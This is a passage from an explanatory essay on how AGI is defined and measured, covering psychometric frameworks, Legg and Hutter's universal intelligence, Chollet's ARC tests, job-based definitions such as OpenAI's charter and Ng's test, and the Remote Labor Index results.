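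This finding would be important if it held up, but the last period contains only four models, so one unusual model can change the whole pattern. Krakauer says the data cannot confirm a second factor.

Even a perfect general factor would not show that any model is generally intelligent. Spearman's *g* describes how scores vary across a population, so a set of models could have a general factor even if they all did terribly on every test. The finding matters more for choosing how to weight scores in an average. When one factor accounts for 90% of the differences between models, almost any sensible weighting will put them in the same order. If that share is falling, which model ranks first depends increasingly on the weights.

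### Which human?

The frameworks differ in which people they compare AI with, as well as in their arithmetic. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Morris and colleagues use adults with the relevant skill. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company where both groups worked, sets a much higher standard. In 2026 he said that AGI should have every cognitive ability humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. In his view, the system should be able to come up with a famous conjecture as well as solve one.

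Each comparison group can be defended. A broad sample captures what people in general can do. Todd defends the comparison with skilled adults because employers choose specialists for most jobs rather than hiring at random. Typical adults do not produce breakthrough conjectures, so a test based on them cannot detect the kind of originality Hassabis has in mind. But no human meets his standard. The greatest physicist and the greatest painter were different people, and a machine that equalled both, and everyone else, would already be close to what Morris and colleagues call ASI.

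"Skilled" is also imprecise. For English writing, Morris and colleagues would compare a system with adults who are literate and fluent in English, a far larger group than the professional writers Todd's argument suggests. They drop the restriction to skilled people when they rate the image generator Dall-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. The Expert level is supposed to mean better than 90% of people who *can* draw.

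The group of people a model is compared with affects how its scores on different tasks compare with each other, as well as how high those scores are. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) measure a model's jaggedness by first calculating how many standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) it is above or below the human average on each task. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on AIME, a mathematics competition, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation was 3.5. Its score was therefore (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it was 1.02 standard deviations below the human average.

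The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. It fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, which was slightly better at mathematics and much better at the puzzles. Two tasks are only enough to illustrate the method, which is all Morris, Altman and colleagues intend.

Even so, the example shows how much the result depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from experts and the puzzle baseline from people in general. If both came from ordinary adults, Gemini would be further ahead in mathematics and would look more jagged. The result also depends on the test's ceiling. A perfect AIME score is only 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so a model could become vastly better at mathematics and still look less jagged on the index.

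Humans are not equally good at everything either, so Morris, Altman and colleagues compare models with groups of people and count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. "Jagged" therefore means roughly "uneven in ways that humans are not". A model that can do graduate physics but misreads a simple diagram seems bizarre, while a chess grandmaster who cannot cook seems normal, partly because people are used to the grandmaster's mix of abilities.

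This unevenness may persist as models improve. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, representing knowledge as points scattered at random along a line, with the AI estimating what lies between them. Scaling adds points, which reduces the average error, but some gaps remain wider than others. A user's question is more likely to land in a wide gap than a narrow one because wide gaps take up more of the line. Users therefore meet more errors than an average over the gaps would suggest. Real models may not work like this, but the argument explains how a system can improve steadily and still fail in surprising places.

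### Do human tests work on machines?

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities are correlated in known ways. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits backwards probably has a good working memory for other things too, but a model that can do it may have learned only that task. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that tests designed for people might not be valid for computers. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show how each of their ten faculties relates to performance on real tasks.

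Speed is an example of the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues give it 10 points, as much as reasoning, because quick reactions are part of the theory of human abilities they use. Under this scoring, a company could move a model closer to AGI by buying faster hardware, since a machine's speed depends partly on its chips and network connection. Because of this dependence, Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of faculties and suggest measuring it separately.

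Another difference is that Burnell and colleagues list attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) as separate faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues have no domain for any of these, although they include parts of social ability under other headings. They also award three points for generating pictures and short videos, including a video of somebody typing, which few well-educated adults could produce without a camera.

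A deeper problem with borrowing a theory from factor analysis is that the method finds only abilities on which people differ. If every healthy adult can do something about equally well, the analysis will not detect that ability, however important it is. Machines may be weakest at these abilities, and a list drawn from human test results could miss them.

Researchers also disagree about whether AGI should require physical skills. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed that an AGI should be able to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues do not require physical skills, though they allow that a system may need a body to acquire some knowledge of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". Burnell and colleagues include motor control in their taxonomy, as part of the ability to produce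 outputs.

The best argument for leaving physical abilities out of a definition of AGI is that paralysis does not make a person less intelligent. Blindness and deafness don't either, yet visual and auditory tasks account for at least 26 of Hendrycks and colleagues' 100 points, so a blind professor could not get full marks. Their definition is easier to defend as a *sufficient* condition (anything scoring 100 is an AGI) than as a *necessary* one (anything scoring less is not). Burnell and colleagues make a similar allowance in a footnote, saying that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

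### Is "general" always relative to a set of tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" fails as a definition whichever people are chosen for the comparison, because human abilities vary too much with education, culture and tools to provide a fixed standard. Majumdar also argues that humans are not fully general, because they are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and are very bad at others, such as large-scale arithmetic.

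Under Majumdar's alternative, every claim about AGI depends on four things: a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as time, memory and computing power. A system's generality is its average score across the tasks, weighted by how often each comes up. Suppose one system scores 90% on written tasks and 30% on visual ones, and another scores 60% on both. If four-fifths of the tasks are written, the first system averages 78% and is the more general of the two. If four-fifths are visual, it averages 42% and is the less general. Majumdar concludes that without these details, "this system is AGI" is undefined rather than false.

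Three further results follow from a formal version of this set-up. First, a system can stop qualifying as an AGI after an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks, if the change shifts weight to tasks on which it fails badly. Second, when resources are finite, learning on one family of tasks can help only to a limited extent on others. Third, no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is an AGI. This is related to Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs do. The result also applies to an AI judging itself, so Majumdar objects to plans in which an AI improves itself and certifies its own generality.

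Generality is relative here largely because it is assumed to mean an average over a mix of tasks, which depends on the mix. Even universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's measure over all computable tasks, has to give the tasks weights. A relative term can still be useful. "Fluent in French" also depends on which conversations one has in mind, and examiners can test it. "Human-level" is an attempt to specify the mix by pointing to the tasks people do.

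To address the worry about hidden failures, Morris and colleagues propose that testers keep adding new tasks. If a system keeps passing them, they argue, any remaining failures will be "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant". This works well if failures become rarer and stranger as systems improve, but less well for a jagged system, which may fail at things that people find easy and do every day.

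The fragility result also matters less for a system that passes comfortably. If scores run from 0 to 100, moving 2% of the weight from some tasks to others can change the average by at most two points, so a system that averages 95 when the pass mark is 90 would still pass. A slight change that affects *every* task can lower the average further, as when rewording the questions makes a model fail many it had passed.

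Certification does not require a method that works for every conceivable agent. A driving test is informative even though it cannot prove that someone will never crash. If testers draw 1,000 tasks at random from an agreed mix and a system passes 950, they can estimate its true pass rate on that mix as 95%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points, but they cannot extend the estimate to a different mix.

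Majumdar's four requirements are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a proof that AGI is meaningless, and the leading definitions do not meet all four. Morris and colleagues give percentiles but no list of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues give tasks and weights but leave much of the scoring to each grader. Burnell and colleagues specify the people and the faculties, but many of the tests do not exist yet, with large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. The survey definitions are clearer about budgets, since they limit what the machines may cost compared with human workers.

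## Should AGI be judged by how well it learns what it was not taught?

A model can pass an exam by working out the answers or because its training data included very similar questions, and its score doesn't show which. Some researchers therefore define intelligence as the ability to learn and adapt, rather than as the skills that result. By their standard, an AGI would be a system that can learn an unfamiliar task about as readily as a person can, regardless of what it can already do.

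The two best-known versions of this idea are mathematical. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, add up an agent's success across every task a computer could set. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measures how much knowledge and practice a system needs to reach a given level of skill. They disagree about whether intelligence should be measured relative to humans and whether a system should get credit for what it already knows.

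### Success in every computable world

Legg and Hutter borrow their set-up from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards much as an animal learns from treats. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The environment could be a chess game, a maze or a job. The agent is not told the goal and has to learn what to do from the rewards.

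The agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer program can describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ over its lifetime. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where this total cannot exceed 1.

K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string needs a program about as long as the string itself.

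The term 2^(−K(μ)) is each environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward using Occam's razor.

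Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever it changes its choice. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then earn a bigger one for sliding down. The third is chess. The complexities and rewards below are invented, and a real chess program would be far longer.

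| Environment | K, in bits | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing direction | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Slide | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.001** | **0.1125** |

The learner's score is 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.1125, more than a hundred times the chess program's. Legg and Hutter want this result, since a chess program can't adapt to even the simplest new game. But under the same weights, also becoming perfect at chess would raise the learner's score by only about 0.001.

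### AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its world and considers simpler worlds more probable. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the hypotheses that predicted something else. It then considers every possible sequence of actions and every way the world might respond, and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. It tries unfamiliar things when what it learns is likely to lead to more reward later, and stops once it is certain enough about how the world works.

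AIXI has the best average score, but not the best score in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player would say yes, but the man will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A very dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

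Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those run forever, and no general method can tell them from programs that are merely slow (the "halting problem"). Even if K were known, computing the expected reward over all possible futures would be impractical. Researchers have built approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues say the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to make steady gains.

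Universal intelligence depends on K too, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by running the agent in a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test this way isn't straightforward.

The choice of weights is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, so in a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments and have a large weight. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but concede that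 they have no elegant solution.

The bigger problem for judging AGI is that an agent's average performance across all computable worlds may be a poor measure of how well it does in this one. Legg and Hutter themselves suspect that humans might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. If so, the measure could rank a program above a person even though nobody would call the program an AGI. Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the tasks to those of current or future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

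### How to buy skill

Chollet rejects a single absolute scale for all intelligence. Like Majumdar, he considers humans specialised. For example, they are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but much worse at finding the longest route, and they can hardly picture four dimensions. Chollet concludes that researchers should measure AI on tasks that matter to humans and compare it with humans.

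Chollet's main argument is that a high level of skill doesn't show intelligence, because developers can produce skill by writing their own knowledge into a program or by giving it more training data. He imagines a program that stores an enormous table of situations in a video game, each paired with a good action. When the program meets a new situation, it looks up the most similar one and copies the action. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but it would be useless at a game that wasn't in the table.

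People find this hard to accept because inferring intelligence from skill works for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A chess computer, however, may play well using a method that doesn't work for anything else.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*. Leaving out some detail, each task contributes this amount to a system's score:

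value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Value* is how much the tester cares about the task, and *skill* is the level the system reaches. The other three terms are measured against the shortest program that does the task well enough. *Priors* are the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies. *Experience* is the relevant new information the system receives during training. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the shortest program still missing after accounting for both the initial system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. The score is an average over tasks and accounts for the different courses of training a system might go through.

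Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. If the first needs 0.2 of experience and the second needs 0.6, the last part of the formula is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.2) = 1.25 for the first and 0.5/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.625 for the second. By this measure, the first system is twice as intelligent on that task. A system with the whole solution built in would score zero, because the task's difficulty for that system would be zero.

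Legg and Hutter's measure gives an agent a higher score for learning fast, but also for starting with the right strategy, since such an agent loses nothing while it learns. Chollet disagrees, and his measure counts that head start against the agent.

Both measures use the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate either one exactly for a real system. Chollet presents his formula as a guide for research and test design, and says it isn't the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

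### From the formula to the ARC puzzles

Chollet's practical test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker gets three attempts, and the answer must be exactly right.

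The design follows from the formula. Every puzzle has a different rule, so solving one shouldn't help much with the next. The small number of examples limits experience. To keep priors equal, Chollet uses only knowledge that he thinks people have from birth or soon after. This includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, along with counting small numbers and basic geometry, but not words or cultural symbols. This is his answer to the objection that humans bring prior knowledge too, although he admits that psychologists are still unsure exactly what people are born with.

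Chollet also admitted that nobody had shown that success at the puzzles predicted success at anything else. Aguilera Briones argues that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet warned that the 1,000 puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts.

The test remained difficult for AI systems for five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The best score in the 2024 competition was 53.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) attributes the later rise in scores to models that reason at length before answering. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. People take about 300 seconds to solve each of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the first version.

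The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now believes that AI companies' training has covered both versions densely, whether on purpose or by accident. If it is right, training has given models skill at a test that Chollet designed to make such skill hard to gain through training. Developers don't need the secret puzzles for this training. A model can invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that ARC material was in its training, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that.

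### A game without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may be able to press five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. They have no written rules, and AI models are told little more than that they are playing a game and should win.

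The player therefore has to find out what the controls do, how objects behave and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the other games in the test.

Scores depend on the number of actions a player takes, including exploratory ones. A model's private reasoning and internal tool use don't count. For each level, the Foundation divides a typical human's number of actions by the model's and squares the result. If the human takes 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. If the model takes 100, it gets 1%. A model that beats the human figure gets a small, capped bonus.

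Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that finished only the first three levels, using as many actions on each as the human, would score 6/15, or 40%. If it used twice as many actions on each, it would score 10%.

This scoring makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that finished every level but took five times as many actions as the human would score 4%, which looks like near-total failure. That score depends on the choice to square the ratio of human to model actions. Without squaring, the same model would score 20%.

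The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games depends on how the Foundation chose them. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the Foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two completed it. Many games had six or more successful players, but a typical person can't necessarily solve every one. The human figure for each level also comes only from people who finished that level.

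At the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best result, 0.5%. GPT-6 Astra and the other models of late 2026 came out after that, so the result is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, which shows that the model could read the grid and play well once it had a suitable strategy. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. This suggests that the harness supplied a strategy for particular kinds of game rather than a general ability to learn.

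The Foundation excludes such harnesses from its official scores because it wants to measure the AI's intelligence, not the engineers'. Excluding a harness built around known games makes sense, but it is harder to justify excluding a general-purpose memory or note-taking tool, which might be part of any product. The Foundation expects the best general ideas to end up in the models anyway, as step-by-step reasoning did.

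Keeping most of the games private and different from the public ones should slow down training for the test but can't prevent it, because developers can still build thousands of games in the same style. A learning test of this kind probably has to keep changing, which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

### Limited resources and limited data

ARC-AGI-3 counts each action against a model's score but ignores the computing power used to choose that action, so similar scores can hide large differences in computing use. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems with similar accuracy on ARC tests can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

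In a 1995 definition quoted by Legg and Hutter, Pei Wang describes intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources". AIXI would not meet this definition at all, since it has unlimited resources and never has to decide what is worth thinking about.

Legg and Hutter reply that resource limits don't belong in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against scoring intelligence per unit of resources, but a weaker one against Wang's point that real systems always face such limits and that coping with them is much of what an intelligent system has to do.

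Joscha Bach applies a similar standard to data. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to devour the entire internet, or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. Humans learn from far less text. Genewein and colleagues mention collections of training text with three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about three billion words in 70 years, so such a collection holds several hundred times as much text as that person would read.

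That comparison is a little unfair to the models. People also learn from seeing, hearing and handling things, and they inherit a brain that evolution shaped over millions of years. Chollet doubts that this inheritance includes much detailed knowledge, because evolution can pass on only what stays stable and useful over very long periods. He thinks people learn most of what they know during their own lifetimes. If he is right, evolution explains how people learn so fast but supplies little of their knowledge.

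The judgment also depends on what counts as the learner. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the process that trains a language model, not with the finished model. The training process learns slowly and needs trillions of words, while the finished model can sometimes learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. In Chollet's formula, the training text counts as experience for the training process and as priors for the finished model, but only if it is relevant to the task. A model that had read the whole internet could therefore still get a high score for learning a truly new game, though Bach would give it less credit.

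### Could an AI rediscover relativity?

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence in terms of adaptation, and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". Science is a natural test of learning without a teacher, because scientists try to find out things nobody knows yet. But the test is hard to grade, because there is no known answer to check a new discovery against, and a model's training data may include the answer to any past one.

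Demis Hassabis has proposed a way round this, which he calls the Einstein Test (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Developers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein had developed by 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes another version, in which the AI's knowledge stops at 1901 and it has to produce Einstein's 1905 discoveries, including special relativity.

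The independent researcher Michael Hla did something similar, training a model called GPT-1900 to try to rediscover light quanta and both theories of relativity, according to an AI-written news summary, 金融界's *AI凭爱因斯坦1911年知识能否在1915年提出相对论，研究者训练GPT-1900尝试发现光量子等* (2026).

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that today's language models would fail. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, from induction, which finds general rules in many observations. Einstein had too few observations for induction, and he couldn't deduce his premises because deduction starts from them. He needed a third kind of reasoning, *abduction*, which comes up with a new explanation. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly have done the deductions if someone had given it Einstein's assumptions, but couldn't have made the "jump" to those assumptions.

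This is a clear prediction, but the evidence so far doesn't settle it. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, among AI's recent achievements. The proof shows that solutions can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Finding it may have taken originality, but people had already stated the question precisely, whereas Einstein had to work out what the question was.

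AIXI wouldn't need to jump to a new theory, because it considers every computable theory from the start. Coming up with new ideas is hard only for a system that can't consider everything, which supports Wang's view that limits are central to intelligence. Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful than Zahavy about current methods. They suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of how AIXI learns, though they say the argument isn't conclusive.

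Passing the Einstein Test would be impressive if the developers could show that no later physics had leaked into the training text, for example through a misdated book or a modern footnote. They would also have to avoid giving hints, because asking a model to reconsider gravity, space and time gives away part of the discovery.

Passing the test might show that a model is an AGI, but failing it would mean much less. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, so the model might fail for lack of data. Bach might count that as a fair reason to fail it, but we would learn little from it about a model trained on modern text. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity, and they were all generally intelligent, so a model could fail the test and still be an AGI.

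### Does slow learning matter if the work gets done?

A business that uses an AI to do its accounts might not care that the model needed a million examples to learn what a trainee could learn from fifty. Developers pay for training once and can then run as many copies as they like. Chollet partly agrees, saying that measuring skill is perfectly appropriate when the task itself is the goal.

The ARC Prize Foundation thinks today's models fall short of AGI, but it also expects AI agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. In its view, today's reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and their answers can be checked exactly. Programming meets both conditions. In other fields, people have to collect the data and build the checks first, which costs money, so automation will spread to wherever the investment pays off.

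How much learning matters in practice therefore depends on how much of the work is new. Once trained, a slow learner can do a stable job indefinitely. If the rules change every month, or each client wants something different, somebody has to keep retraining it, and that person is still doing part of the job. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could take over that part too. But if companies can collect data and retrain models faster than the work changes, a system could fail every test of learning in this section and still leave people with very little to do.

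## Should AGI be judged by the work it can do?

Under some definitions, a system counts as AGI if it can do people's jobs, regardless of how it thinks or learns. This approach is appealing because most people care more about whether AI could replace them than about how it would do on a psychologist's test. It also seems easier to check, since people judge each other's work every day, but researchers still have to decide how much work is enough and who should judge it.

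### The employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a human in a typed conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as the Foresight Institute quotes him. The fraction of jobs machines could do would then measure progress towards human-level AI.

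*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, compares the employment test with two others. In the "coffee test", a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In Goertzel's "robot college student test", it has to enrol at a university, take classes and get a degree. MIRI considers the employment test more demanding than either. Nilsson's lecture slides list jobs including financial examiner, computer programmer, receptionist and housekeeping cleaner.

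Measuring the fraction of jobs a machine can do lets people follow progress without agreeing on a pass mark, but the result depends on how they count jobs. If a country had 1,000 job titles, a machine that could do 500 rare ones would score 50% by title, even if those jobs employed only 5% of workers. Employers are the natural judges of whether a machine can do a job, but they may have very different ideas of acceptable work.

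Nilsson's wording, like Grace and colleagues' survey question, seems to allow a separate narrow program for each job. If so, such programs could meet his standard and replace workers such as receptionists even if no general intelligence existed.

### OpenAI's charter

The best-known definition based on work is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test in requiring systems to do better than people rather than just do the job, but more lenient in requiring this for only "most" work.

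The charter doesn't specify who judges whether systems qualify as AGI or which humans they have to outperform. "Most" is just as vague, since it could be measured by hours, wages or the number of different tasks.

OpenAI has made a promise that depends on this vague wording, which would do little harm if it appeared only in a mission statement. The company has committed to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To keep the promise, someone would have to estimate the odds of reaching a threshold that nobody has defined precisely.

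OpenAI has not kept to one definition either. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. Fortune (2025) paraphrases OpenAI's public definition as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. The word "cognitive" excludes most of what builders and cleaners do, and "as well as" lowers the standard from beating people to matching them. A system could meet Fortune's version years before it met the charter's.

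### A remote job set by a judge

One way to make these definitions more concrete is to give the AI a job. In *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes doing this with a "Turing-AGI Test". He objects that AGI has become "a term of hype" and hopes that a clear test would lower inflated expectations.

The test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work. For example, the subject might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

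Ng's test has two advantages over an ordinary benchmark. The judge doesn't reveal the job in advance, so developers can't train a model on it. The training period also tests whether the AI can learn on the job, as Chollet would want. Ng prefers work to conversation because the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the original Turing test, showed that imitating human typing errors helped fool the judges.

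Ng leaves open how many jobs an AI must do to pass. Suppose an AI can do 70% of all remote jobs. If the judge picks one at random, the AI has a 70% chance of passing. If it must pass five jobs picked this way, its chance falls to about 17% (0.7⁵). Keeping the job secret stops developers from preparing for it, but only testing the AI on more jobs can show breadth. A judge who knows where models are weak can also set a much harder job than one who doesn't.

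### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, took a different approach and agreed on a list. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
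2. Do the same for a new novel, going beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert.
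7. Write fiction and non-fiction books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage describe four of the ten tasks as things an ordinary adult could do, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. An AI can fail only two of the ten, so it must pass at least two of the hardest four. It must therefore do much more than an average worker can. One reader commented that the prize-winning tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

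Marcus and Brundage have to agree on the panel of judges, who can consult anyone and take months to decide. After a mathematician raised concerns about the mathematics task, Marcus and Brundage made it more precise. The AI now has to translate 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. They left the judges to decide what "Pulitzer-caliber" means, which would be hard to define as precisely.

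Marcus and Brundage, unlike Nilsson, rule out using ten completely separate systems, though they allow some tailoring to each task. They suggest a generous limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A $1 million legal brief would show that AI could write one, but no law firm would pay that much for it.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. As a financial bet, this would be fair only if Brundage had about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000). But the money is mostly symbolic, because both have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins. More usefully, a sceptic and an optimist agreed in advance that eight passes would be strong evidence of generality.

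### How much remote work can AI do?

The most direct measurement so far uses real freelance projects. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers and contacted the makers of other digital work they found online. The resulting 240 projects cover fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the necessary files and the work a professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9.

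An AI agent gets the brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators decide whether the result satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. The percentage of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

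In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is a very large improvement in 13 months, though 41.3% is short of "most" work, even within this set of projects. Mazeika and colleagues excluded from the set physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work that is hard to inspect on their web platform, such as back-end software. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork. The models are good at coding, so leaving out back-end programming probably lowers their scores, but leaving out clients who change their minds probably raises them.

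A rate of 100% is also above the level of any individual human, because each project compares the AI with a specialist in that field. An architect would fail nearly all the game development projects, and even a second game developer would probably lose some comparisons. An AI with a rate of 41.3% can already do a wider range of these projects than almost any individual freelancer, but a client with a particular project would still be safer hiring the right specialist.

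Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work. Its researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job and failed on every task, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded his experiment to a set of jobs Epoch does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to find the relevant background and use tools, and Epoch holds them to the standard it expects of its staff. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65%.

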